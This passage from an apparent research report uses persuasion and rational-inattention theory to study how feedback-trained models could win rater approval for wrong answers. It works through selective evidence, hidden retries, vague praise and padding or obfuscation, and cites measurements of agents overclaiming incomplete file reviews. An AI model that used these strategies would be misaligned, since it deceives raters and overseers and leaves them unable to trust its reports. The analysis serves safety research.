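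Suppose the sender can also choose how much evidence to show. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), its best strategy is then close to claiming a state that may be better than the true one and supplying a large body of evidence that mimics what the claimed state would produce. In the example, a wrong answer with 24 relevant facts will typically have about 7 in its favour and 17 against. The sender can show the 7 favourable facts and 3 of the others, which matches the 70% favourable share that a right answer would have on average. A rater who took these ten facts for the whole record would put the chance that the answer is right at about 97%.

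A justification that mentions some evidence against the answer can therefore be just as selective as one that mentions none. High-quality evidence partly offsets the problem, because some outcomes are so rare in the worse state that a sender cannot find enough of them to make it look like the better state. The analysis takes the amount of data as given and leaves open how much a sender would gather if gathering it took resources.

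A model can also keep producing new evidence until it gets a favorable result. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, sender and receiver both see one initial experiment, and the sender may then run others in private. The receiver sees an extra experiment only if the sender discloses its outcome, so she can't tell how many gave unfavorable results.

Suppose half of all programs are right, and an unreliable test passes 70% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones each time it runs. A pass on a single run should raise the rater's belief that the program is right from 50% to 70%. If the model can run the test up to five times and report only a passing run, 99.8% of right programs and 83% of wrong ones will pass at least once, so a reported pass should raise the rater's belief only to 55%.

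A sender who can hide experiments may still be limited in which beliefs it can produce. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can prove each result but not that it has disclosed them all. He shows that, under a requirement he calls continuous disclosure, the whole series of private experiments amounts to choosing a single signal. The sender's best option again comes from a concave closure, restricted to the beliefs that such signals can produce. But the receiver in this model allows for the missing results, which many of Jin and colleagues' participants did not do.

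### What a rater can know about omissions

How much unraveling protects a rater depends on what she knows about the evidence the model could have shown. If she knows that a test suite has 34 tests and the model reports that 12 passed, she should conclude that the other 22 failed, since a model with 13 passes would have reported 13. If the model writes its own tests, she doesn't know how many it discarded, and 12 passes may mean very little.

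When the model answers from a supplied document, the rater knows that the evidence exists and roughly how much text there is. Suppose ten sentences in a long passage bear on the question and the model quotes two that support its answer. Those quotations justify a 54% belief that the answer is right. If she instead read a random fifth of the passage, she would find two of the ten on average, and if both supported the answer, her belief should be 84%. Wen and colleagues' raters had time to read about that much. Cherry-picked quotations do appear after feedback training, as a later section describes.

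Failed attempts are the hardest omission to notice, because a finished answer may show no trace of them. If an agent tries three methods and reports only the one that worked, the rater may not know there was anything to disclose. Unless she can see the log, she is in the same position as Dye's investors.

Recent measurements suggest that AI agents often do not report such gaps. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) covers review tasks that required agents to read a set of files, some with planted defects. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, so about 40% to 65% of all runs ended in a misleading report. Runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs that opened every file.

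The study counts a report as misleading if it claims a complete review that the agent's own context contradicts, or if it leaves the gap undisclosed. A claim to have read everything is cheap talk, and a rater can discount it. If the report doesn't mention coverage, the theory implies that she should take the omission as a sign that the review was incomplete, because the agent's context records which files it opened and the agent could easily have listed them. She can apply this rule without a log. An agent trained on the approval of raters who followed it would have a reason to say what it had read, although it could still lie unless someone checked the list.

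The benchmark in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tests reporting separately from the rest of the task. Each test gives the model a tool call that has already failed, so the evaluator knows exactly what evidence the model has. The evaluator scores whether the final report stays within that evidence, and counts concrete details as fabricated if they could only have come from the missing result. When the models followed a structured policy for reporting evidence, they made unsupported claims at a substantially lower rate and still gave useful responses at a high rate.

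The benchmark fixes the evidence in advance, which supplies the knowledge that Grossman's buyers have and ordinary raters usually lack. Its results apply to tasks in which a tool has visibly failed, but they don't show how a model would report if it could quietly try again and keep only the successful attempt. In that case, raters need a record of every attempt or a rule requiring the model to report them all, which a later section discusses.

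## Short annotation times and rationally inattentive raters

Raters can't use hard evidence without checking it or distrust an omission without noticing it. Both take time, and a rater may reasonably decide that a closer look isn't worth it. Economists study such decisions with the theory of rational inattention, which grew out of work by Christopher Sims. It describes someone who could learn almost anything about a question but, because learning takes effort, learns only as much as seems worthwhile. A model trained on such raters' verdicts can win approval for a wrong answer by making a full check look unnecessary.

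### What attention costs

The theory usually makes the cost of attention proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a rater believes that an answer is right with probability p, then

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

cost of attention = λ × (entropy before looking − average entropy after looking)

Entropy is highest at p = 50% and zero when the rater is certain. The number λ is the price of attention.

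Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 to the rater, a wrong one is worth 0, and λ is 0.455. The numbers in this section are this report's own illustrations. She starts out thinking either verdict is equally likely to be right. Becoming certain would take effort worth 0.32 and raise her expected payoff by 0.5, a net gain of 0.18. Looking only until she is 90% sure of either verdict would take effort worth 0.17 and raise her expected payoff by 0.4, a net gain of 0.23. So she stops at 90%, and one verdict in ten is wrong.

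Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that the choices of such a person follow a logit rule. If approving a particular answer is worth a, rejecting it is worth r, and she approves a share P of all answers, then

probability of approving = P × e^(a/λ) / (P × e^(a/λ) + (1 − P) × e^(r/λ))

When P is one half, it cancels out, leaving the curve that reward models use to predict preferences, with a/λ and r/λ in place of the scores. For any other P, her choices shift towards the verdict that seemed more likely before she looked. As attention becomes harder to give, her choices depend less on the truth and more on her prior.

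The tilt can be large. The rater in the example treats models of different accuracy as follows, without any justification to influence her:

| Accuracy of the model | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 94% | 16% |
| 70% | 96% | 25% |
| 80% | 98% | 44% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

In the last row the rater approves everything without looking. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the theory by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), describes the same behaviour in an employer who doesn't read job applications when her expectations are strong enough. She accepts the applicants if her expectations of them are high and rejects them if they are low.

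Doubling the value of a right verdict has the same effect as halving λ. With an 80% accurate model, either change would cut the share of wrong answers that the rater approves from 44% to 5%. Mistaken beliefs do extra damage because they also distort what the rater attends to, as Maćkowiak and colleagues point out. If she thinks that a model is right 80% of the time and the true figure is 60%, she looks less closely than she should and approves 44% of wrong answers, compared with 16% if she knew the true figure. She believes that 90% of her approvals are correct, but only 77% are.

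A reward model can also learn the raters' bias. If raters expect answers in a certain style to be good and check them less closely, the model will learn to score that style higher, because its training data includes their choices but not how much attention went into them.

The entropy formula is a convenient assumption, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other information costs lead to other choice rules. The formula also fits some tasks badly. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although the formula can treat the two tasks as equally hard. They also describe an experiment in which people made larger errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, which the formula does not predict. Raters may similarly miss a bug in a part of a program where bugs are rare. Maćkowiak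 and colleagues think the theory best describes repeated decisions, in which people have had time to learn what to look at. Rating hundreds of similar answers is repetitive, but raters seldom find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

### Checks that never happen

Suppose now that the rater can't check an answer partly. A full check costs c and tells her for certain whether the answer is right. A right verdict is still worth 1. If her posterior after reading the justification is q, approving without a check gives her q on average, and checking gives her 1 − c. She therefore skips the check when

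q ≥ 1 − c

The sender only has to raise the rater's posterior to 1 − c, so 1 − c replaces the approval threshold in the earlier ceiling, and the rater approves at most a fraction p/(1 − c) of the answers. *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková, 2018) gives a general version for checks with an entropy-based cost. The sender's best signal there solves an ordinary persuasion problem with the added constraint that the receiver never gathers her own information.

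For a model that is right 60% of the time, the limits are:

| Cost of a full check (c) | Posterior at which she skips it | Answers approved | Answers wrong and approved | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 7% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 75% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 86% | 26% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

The second row repeats the running example. If the rater could not check, she would approve anything with a posterior of at least one half, so the model could get every answer approved. The option to check therefore protects her even though she never uses it.

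The sender's justifications can make a rater better off while making the developer's labels worse. Without justifications, a rater with c = 0.1 would check every answer, make no mistakes and get a net payoff of 0.9 per answer. With the sender's best justifications, she checks nothing and her payoff rises to 0.93, but 7% of the developer's labels are wrong. With c = 0.3, she gains about 0.04 per answer and 26% of the labels are wrong. The developer could prefer that she check every answer, but c is subtracted from her payoff, not the developer's.

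These limits assume that the rater knows the model's policy. If she doesn't, skipping checks can also keep her from noticing that the policy has changed.

### When reading the justification is itself work

In the last example, reading took no effort but checking did. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a receiver who must make an effort to see the sender's message. She knows beforehand how informative the messages are, and her effort sets the probability that she sees one. If she doesn't see one, she decides based on her prior. Dall'Ara finds that the sender reveals more when seeing the message takes a little effort than when it takes none.

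The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's best investigation. A receiver in that position won't read a message if reading takes any effort, so the sender has to make reading worthwhile. In the running example, the rater loses 600 whether she rejects all 1,000 answers or approves 150 wrong ones. If reading each justification adds 0.1 to her loss, or 100 in total, she will read them only if the wrong approvals add no more than 500. The sender can then get at most 125 wrong answers approved instead of 150, and the highest false positive rate falls from 37.5% to about 31%. If reading adds 0.3 per justification, the rate falls to about 19%. Above 0.6, even perfectly honest justifications aren't worth reading, and she rejects everything.

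This protection fails if the model is accurate enough that the rater approves answers without reading their justifications, because the sender then has no incentive to make the justifications worth reading. It also fails if the sender doesn't lose approvals when raters stop paying attention. This happens when the reward model stays fixed during training, because it keeps scoring justifications as if raters still read them.

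Dall'Ara also finds that, under fairly general assumptions, the sender's best strategy is upper censorship. The sender reveals quality below a cutoff and sends the same message for all quality above it. The result requires that the receivers' thresholds cluster around a single peak, so that the share of receivers who approve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

To see why, suppose that the rater's average gain from approving answers with a given justification runs from −3 to 3, and that raters approve as follows:

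| Rater's gain from approving | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who approve | 5% | 12% | 27% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If the sender accurately describes two weak answers, worth −1 and −3, they win 27% and 5% of the time, an average of 16%. If it gives both the same vague description, their average worth is −2 and each wins 12% of the time. For two good answers, worth 1 and 3, accurate descriptions win an average of 84% of the time and a shared vague one wins 88%. The sender therefore does best by being specific about weak answers and vague about good ones. A model trained to this optimum would praise most of its answers in the same terms and describe the flaws of its worst ones in detail.

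Dall'Ara also shows that if a sender offers a menu of signals and each receiver chooses one by reporting her type, some single signal would produce exactly the same effort and decisions. A chatbot therefore gains nothing by asking raters which kind of justification they would like. To exploit differences between raters, it would have to learn their thresholds in some other way.

*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) instead models a receiver who must make an effort to process the message itself, and who misreads it more often the less attention she gives it. The usual advice to a sender, to recommend an action and say no more, fails here because she would sometimes ignore the recommendation. If the two want different decisions, the sender may also distract her with detail about the cases in which they disagree, so that she makes more mistakes in the sender's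 favour, such as buying a poor product. In this model too, the sender's message tends to be more informative when attention takes more effort.

The approval shares in the example also show how detail can work in this way, if we read them as one rater's chance of approving. She would fairly reliably recognise a single message that covered all the bad answers. When the sender describes each bad answer separately, she sometimes mistakes the least bad one for an acceptable answer. The example holds her chances fixed, though. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, an earlier presentation of their work, stress that the receiver's whole response curve changes with the sender's strategy. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, find that two senders who compete for her attention may reveal more than one would.

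### Why a helpful sender may leave things out

A sender who wants the receiver to decide well can still have reasons to withhold information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a sender who cares only about the quality of the decision, not the effort it takes, and shows that full information is always best if and only if there is one issue to learn about. When the only question is whether an answer is right or wrong, a helpful sender should show everything, because the receiver can't waste attention on the wrong question. With several issues, she may spend it on the less important ones.

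In a follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) work out what such a sender should withhold. In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student answers with a number between −1 and 1 and loses the square of its distance from the correct answer. The teacher wants the highest possible score, but the student also wants to limit effort.

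Telling "true" from "uncertain" takes the student as much effort as telling "true" from "false", but is worth only a quarter as much, because the possible error is half as large. Once attention is expensive enough, a student who has all the information blurs the smaller distinction. The teacher can prevent this by presenting some of the true and false questions as uncertain. That label then stands for a mixture, so learning it involves a smaller change of belief and less effort, and the student pays attention to all three labels. If the three answers are equally common, their formulas give these results:

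| Price of attention in their model | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveal everything |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and false questions as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 2 | Present the uncertain questions as true or false |
| Above 2 | Nothing helps, since the student ignores any lesson |

At an attention cost of 0.8, the teacher should mislabel about one in five of the true and false questions. The student gets those wrong but does better overall than with complete information.

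Bloedel and Segal reach a similar conclusion for a receiver who must decide whether to take an action. A helpful sender should give a definite recommendation when a wrong decision would do serious harm, and full details when the decision is close and little depends on it. Bloedel explains in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a summary for general readers, that this makes the receiver pay more attention to cases of medium importance. Such a case might not be worth reading carefully on its own, but if it shares a message with the most important cases, misreading the message would do more harm, so she reads it more carefully.

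The result changes if the receiver has a fixed amount of attention instead of choosing how much to give. Bloedel and Segal show that a helpful sender should then reveal everything, since the receiver can ignore whatever she doesn't need. This matters for how developers organise rating. A rater who must spend exactly ten minutes on each answer is close to the fixed case, while one who earns a flat fee per answer and may submit early chooses how much attention to give. A good summary can improve the second rater's verdicts by getting her to read more carefully.

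A sender needs commitment even when it wants what the receiver wants, because a sender that is free to say anything has a reason to exaggerate for attention. Bloedel and Segal find that, without commitment, it can convey at most which of the two actions is better.

Short annotation times complicate the advice to treat missing evidence as bad news. When a model leaves out half of its evidence, the omission might hide weaknesses or help the rater focus on what matters. If raters penalize both kinds of omission equally, training would push models towards long, exhaustive answers that raters have no time to read.

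### How long raters take

Several research projects have published logs of rating times. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.73 minutes to score one against a rubric (a list of criteria). For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges for very long videos, paid crowd workers judged pairs of answers, and each worker's median time was between 7 and 11 minutes. Rating times in commercial work may differ.

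Raters can take very different amounts of time on the same task. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To read both stories in full, the fastest would have had to read more than 550 words a minute, over twice an ordinary reading speed, with no time left to think about the ratings. The study found that annotators kept a steady pace and showed no sign of rushing. But rational inattention would also produce a steady pace, since someone who has settled on how closely to read will go on reading that way.

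Longer annotation times don't reliably go with better judgments in these logs. In *JudgmentBench*, annotators were better at telling stronger outputs from weaker ones when they compared them than when they filled in rubrics, although comparing took less than half as long. The advantage was similar however long they took. They still chose the better output in only 66.9% of comparisons, and *JudgmentBench* estimates, under one assumption, that about two thirds of the margin above chance was associated with output length. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), where hired annotators took 150 seconds on average, large disagreements often involved either very short times with identical scores for several responses, or times of more than 1,000 seconds. The paper attributes both to carelessness or lost concentration.

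Reducing the effort of comparing answers may matter more than giving raters more time. The *PlaylistEval* interface underlined the differences between the two answers, and 93% of individual ratings matched the intended answer. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the underlining, and the pairs may have been easy to judge anyway.

Asking raters to mark what they noticed also seems to add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to rank two long responses and 455 seconds to rank them and mark the passages they liked or disliked, an increase of 9%. The researchers suspect that the comparison was so demanding that raters had already formed most of these opinions. The marks would give a developer some evidence of what a rater read, which a ranking alone does not.

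### Would more time or money help?

The logs can't show how more time would affect raters' judgments, because these raters mostly set their own pace. A slow rater may be careful or distracted, and hard items take longer. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to assign time limits at random and compare how often raters approve the same wrong answers under each limit.

The theory suggests varying pay separately from the time limit. Wen and colleagues limited raters to three minutes per question and ten per program, and paid $1.50 more per question for a correct verdict. Reading the rest of a passage would take about twelve more minutes, which is worth $1.65 at $8.23 an hour, the average rate in *PlaylistEval*. Even if the reading raised a rater's chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 100%, it would raise her expected pay by only 75 cents. A rater who valued her time at this rate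 would stop early under a longer limit too, so an experiment that extended the limit without changing the pay might show no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter.

How raters use extra time should matter as well. Reading more of the passage gives them information the model didn't select. Rereading a well-written argument for a wrong answer gives them no new information about the answer, unless the argument contains a flaw they missed. An experiment could separate these effects by giving some raters more time with the passage and others more time with only the argument.

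The timing of the measurement would also affect the result. In the costly-check example, cutting the cost of a check from 0.3 to 0.1 would at first eliminate wrong approvals, because the old justifications leave the rater only 70% sure and she would now check every answer that came with one. A model trained on her new verdicts would learn to leave her 90% sure, and she would again stop checking. Wrong approvals would then rise from 0 to 67 per 1,000 answers, compared with 257 before the change. An experiment that gave raters better conditions but kept the old model would therefore overstate the lasting benefit.

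## Length, verbosity and complexity as ways to avoid scrutiny

In the costly-check example, a full check took a fixed amount of effort. But the model writes the answer that the rater has to check, so it can make checking take more effort. This raises the highest false positive rate without making the answers more accurate, even if the rater knows the model's policy.

Economists call this obfuscation, which here means making an answer harder for the receiver to check without adding information. A 400-line program that does the work of 80 lines is an example, if the extra 320 lines only give the rater more to read. Obfuscation in this sense doesn't have to be intentional.

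### Telling obfuscation from detail

Long answers are often innocent. A proof may need ten steps, and some people simply like a full explanation.

An experimenter can test whether detail is necessary by cutting long answers down to their main claims and evidence, then giving both versions to experts with plenty of time. If the experts judge the short versions less accurately, the cut material was informative. If they judge both equally well, but raters given only three minutes approve more wrong answers in the long versions, the extra length was obfuscation.

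To test whether raters just like length, an experimenter must remove the need to check, for example by telling raters that two answers are both correct and asking which they prefer. Raters who still choose the longer one value something other than correctness, perhaps the extra explanation. The same answer can pass more than one of these tests, since a long proof may contain necessary steps, padding and a pleasant introduction.

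### Complexity as a business strategy

Online retailers have used obfuscation to avoid price comparison. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Ellison and Ellison, 2009) studied sellers on Pricewatch, a website that ranked offers of computer parts by price. Comparison was so easy that a retailer who raised the price of its cheapest memory modules by 1% could expect to lose about 20% of its sales.

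Sellers responded by making prices harder to compare. Some listed a module for $1 and added a $40 shipping fee at checkout. Pricewatch then required every seller to offer ground shipping for no more than $11, and one company announced that it would give orders with standard ground shipping lower priority and that they might take two weeks. With customers that sensitive to price, a simple pricing rule predicts markups of 3% to 6%, but the retailer that supplied the data had an average markup of about 12%.

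Ellison and Ellison describe two ways obfuscation can raise profits. First, buyers learn less about prices when searching takes effort. Second, even if buyers correctly infer every price, a very low advertised price mostly attracts bargain hunters who won't pay for upgrades, so sellers have less reason to cut it. Only the first mechanism has a clear counterpart in rating AI answers.

Carlin (2009), in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets*, models firms that complicate their prices to keep some consumers uninformed. This gives the firms market power, and prices may even rise as more firms enter. In the laboratory experiment in *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets*, sellers of identical goods chose a price and split it into one, two or three parts. High-priced sellers chose complicated prices more often than low-priced ones when a computer simulated the buyers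 according to Carlin's model, but the evidence for this pattern was weaker with human buyers.

Competition between senders made them disclose more in the earlier models, but it may do less against complexity. In experiments reported in the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, complex pricing led to higher prices, and more competition generally reduced the harm without eliminating it. Similarly, a rival chatbot can offer a clear answer, but it can't make its opponent's answer easier to check.

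### When a confusing answer wins approval

A rater is closer to a certifier, such as an agency that rates financial products. Perez-Richet and Prady's *Complicating to Persuade?* (2012) quotes George Soros's complaint that before the 2008 crisis these products became so complicated that the authorities could no longer calculate the risks and relied on the banks' own methods.

In their model, a sender knows whether its product is good and chooses how complex to make its report. Each product has a natural level of complexity, and departing from it lowers the sender's payoff. The receiver sees how complex the report is, decides how well to understand it, then forms an impression and approves or rejects the product. More complexity makes each step of understanding harder, so she settles for understanding less. *The Good, the Bad and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2021) also defines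 complexity by how hard it makes learning about quality.

Bad senders can imitate good ones, so in equilibrium both choose the same complexity, and the receiver learns nothing about quality from that choice. Complexity still affects her decision, and the direction of the effect depends on whether her prior is above the approval threshold.

Suppose her impression of an answer is a number that averages m for right answers and −m for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 and a normal distribution. The better she understands the answers, the larger m is. With p as the prior, and W and R as the costs of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, she approves if her impression is above

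cutoff = ln(((1 − p) / p) × (W / R)) / (2m)

With an approval threshold of 80%, W is four times R, and the formula gives these approval rates:

| Rater's understanding (m) | Model right 60% of the time: right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Model right 90% of the time: right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 88% | 3% | 96% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 7% | 92% | 28% |
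| 0.6 | 41% | 8% | 90% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 3% | 95% | 85% |

With the 60% accurate model, the rater starts out inclined to reject answers, so an answer has to convince her. If she understands little, almost no answer will, so a good sender should write as clearly as possible. With the 90% accurate model, she starts out inclined to approve and rejects only answers that look wrong to her. The less she understands, the fewer errors she notices, so she approves wrong answers more often with each row down the table.

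As the rater's understanding falls, she at first approves fewer of the 90% accurate model's right answers because she misreads some of them, but then approves more as she becomes less selective. Perez-Richet and Prady show that even a good sender will complicate its report if the receiver's understanding is limited enough, which in this example means m is at most about 0.64. This result assumes the equilibrium that is best for good senders.

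Feedback training rewards a model when the rater approves its answer, whether or not the answer is right. At 90% accuracy, a perfectly clear model would get 90% of its answers approved, while one that kept the rater's understanding at 0.3 would get 94% approved. A model that raters trust therefore has more to gain from obscurity, just as it had the least reason to offer informative evidence in the basic persuasion model.

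Perez-Richet and Prady also find that complexity is harmful whenever the receiver leans towards approval and society leans towards rejection. This can happen if raters' pay gives them reason to approve any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right, users need answers that are at least 80% likely to be right, and the model is right 60% of the time.

### How people read complicated reports

If senders could simplify every answer without effort, the unraveling argument would apply to complexity as it does to silence. Senders with good news would be clear, and receivers would assume the worst about senders who were not. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Complex Disclosure* (2018) with 294 people who played 30 rounds, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver.

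In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as a single number or as up to 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the receiver's guess.

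Senders with bad news made it hard to read. When the secret number was 1 or 2, more than 72% of senders chose reports of 15 numbers or more, and when it was 9 or 10, more than 72% chose five or fewer. This helped senders because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low or in the middle of the range, and they still made this mistake in the second half of the experiment. Repeated feedback had made receivers more sceptical in the researchers' earlier experiment on silence, but here it was not enough to correct the mistake. Time pressure was not the main problem, since fewer than 4% of receivers ran out of time.

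Jin and colleagues identify two sources of error. About 13% of participants were naive about complexity, meaning they overestimated the average secret number behind complex reports. About 34% were overconfident, thinking they had done better on an arithmetic test than they had. In the researchers' statistical model of receivers' guesses, naivety alone could not explain why they guessed too high for middle numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together could.

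A rater who knows that long answers are risky may still be overconfident in her ability to spot mistakes. Suppose 60% of long proofs are right, and she reads one and finds no mistake. If she thinks she would catch 90% of wrong proofs, she should be 94% sure that this one is right. If she would really catch only half, the chance is 75%, which is below her threshold of 80%.

*When competence hurts* (2017) studies a sender whose subject may itself be hard to explain, and finds that a noisy message is then not necessarily bad news. It also finds a "competence curse", in which a smarter receiver can end up with less information than a slightly less able one. Aghamolla and Smith (2023), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, note that company managers use complicated disclosures sometimes to obscure and sometimes to inform, and find that complexity does not steadily rise or fall with a firm's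 performance.

Raters should therefore be suspicious of complexity that the sender could easily have avoided. They can sometimes identify it by comparing two answers to the same question. If one is short and complete, the subject didn't require the other's extra length.

### Length in human preferences

Answers can also grow longer during feedback training because raters like long answers, whether or not length hides anything. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts early evidence from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had achieved over supervised fine-tuning.

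Dubois and colleagues responded in 2024 with a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of answers. They predicted the judge's choices with a formula that included the difference in length, then removed the length term. If a model's quality is worth 0.2 on the scale that reward models use and its extra length is worth 0.6, it wins 69% of comparisons before the correction and 55% after it. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

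This correction may remove too much, because long answers can contain more information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for needlessly long answers, describes research that attributes the advantage of long answers mainly to the information in them. That research compares answers of similar length instead of correcting for length afterwards.

Recent measurements suggest that length has a small effect on which answer a person chooses. In the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The paper concludes that length alone can't effectively separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

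The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also didn't simply pick the longer answer. They compared answers that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality, and the better answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. They would have been right far more often if they had always picked the longer one. But because quality and length almost always went together, these comparisons can't show which of them the lawyers were responding to.

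A preference for longer answers can be more worrying where mistakes are dangerous. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical questions, found that preferred answers were systematically longer than rejected ones, and that preference was negatively associated with safety scores. In longer cases, failures of accuracy and harmlessness rose sharply, but cautious behaviour such as referring the patient elsewhere remained rare.

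According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF greatly amplifies a small bias toward longer answers in preference data. If a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 100 words, length hardly matters between two answers of similar length, but a language model that writes 500 extra words gains half a point, as much as it would from an improvement that 62% of people would prefer. Models also learn to write longer answers much more easily than they learn to be right more often.

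### Correcting for length

Developers can try to remove the length preference from the reward. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that Huang and colleagues (2024) subtracted the part of the score that length predicted. This raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests how well they choose the better answer.

Other corrections have had drawbacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how Bu and colleagues (2025) tested balancing answer lengths in the data and training the reward model to separate length from quality. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, failures more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some newer reward models overcorrect and penalise verbosity.

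*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two corrections during training, a length penalty in the reward and a similar term in the training objective. Both reduced response length only to a limited extent. The paper's own method, which tries to keep the mix of features in the training data close to what people originally preferred, reduced it more.

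*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that fixing one bias in a reward model redirects optimization towards others, because the reward model relies on several features that each carry some information about quality. A model that can no longer raise its reward by writing longer answers might do so through formatting or a confident tone.

Requiring precise answers can also reduce disclosure. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders used vague messages to fool receivers who did not think strategically. When messages had to be precise, they were easier to interpret, but fewer kinds of sender disclosed anything. A developer who strictly limited the length of answers might likewise get answers that leave out caveats.

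### Do raters trust length, or fail to check it?

Long answers might win more approval than they deserve for either of two reasons. Raters may take length as a sign of quality, perhaps because careful people often write more, or they may not have time to check a long answer. The first problem calls for adjusting the scores, and the second for making answers easier to check.

Records of how raters read are consistent with answers being hard to check, but don't establish it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on the screen and had 300 people reveal it with the mouse as they compared answers. On average, raters spent a noticeable time on only 55% of the words in an answer. Some of the skipped words were ones such as "a" and "the", which readers normally skip, but raters also skipped more words towards the end of an answer, so a mistake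 there is more likely to escape notice than one at the start.

However, raters skipped an average of 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in the ones they chose. If unread text were enough to win approval, they would probably have skipped more of the answers they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters recognised weaker answers early and stopped reading. Raters who read less did not disagree with each other more, though raters can agree and still be wrong. The answers were only about 140 words long, so the study didn't test how people read a 2,000-word answer.

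A rater who can't check long answers should not prefer them in general. Suppose a model that is right 60% of the time gives her two answers, a short one she can fully check and a long one she can't. She picks the short answer if it is right and the long one otherwise, so the long answer wins only 40% of comparisons. It would win more than half only if the model were usually wrong. A preference for long answers on easy questions therefore suggests that raters use length as a cue or find long answers more informative.

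The two explanations predict different results in several experiments:

| Experiment | If raters take length as a cue | If raters can't check long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler to right and wrong answers | More approvals for both | More approvals for a model the rater already trusts, fewer for one she doesn't |
| Give raters more time, and pay them to use it | Filler still helps | Filler matters less |
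| Mark the passage that decides whether the answer is right | Filler still helps | Filler matters less |
| Compare long and short answers on harder questions | Long answers keep the same advantage | Long answers gain a larger advantage |

The first experiment separates the explanations best, because they can predict opposite results for it. The second separates them less clearly, because a rater with more time may also rely less on cues.

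*Judging the Judges* (2026) used a similar design on AI judges, padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. The padded answers are essential because a complete answer is both longer and better than a shortened one, so a judge that prefers it could be favouring either length or quality. Mathematics problems would suit a version with human raters. *One Bias After Another* uses them for reward models because an answer can be lengthened or shortened without changing whether it is correct.

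### Whether models obscure their wrong answers

Jin and colleagues observed people choosing obscurity. Senders who knew a secret number could have reported it plainly at no cost, but they made low numbers harder to read than high ones. The evidence about models is less direct. Studies of length in preference data suggest that raters somewhat favour long answers and that training can amplify this preference. Training could therefore lengthen answers to every question without making wrong answers any harder to check than right ones.

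Wen and colleagues' finding that code became less readable after feedback training, which the next section describes, comes closer to showing that training teaches a model to obscure its mistakes. To show this, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers to the same questions, because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more errors. They could measure how long experts take to check each answer before and after training. If the wrong answers became harder to check while the right ones did not, the extra difficulty would be hiding errors. Researchers could also train a second model with an automatic check of correctness instead of human approval. Making answers harder for people to read would not increase that model's reward, so comparing the two models would help rule out other causes.

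## Experiments on what feedback training does to wrong answers

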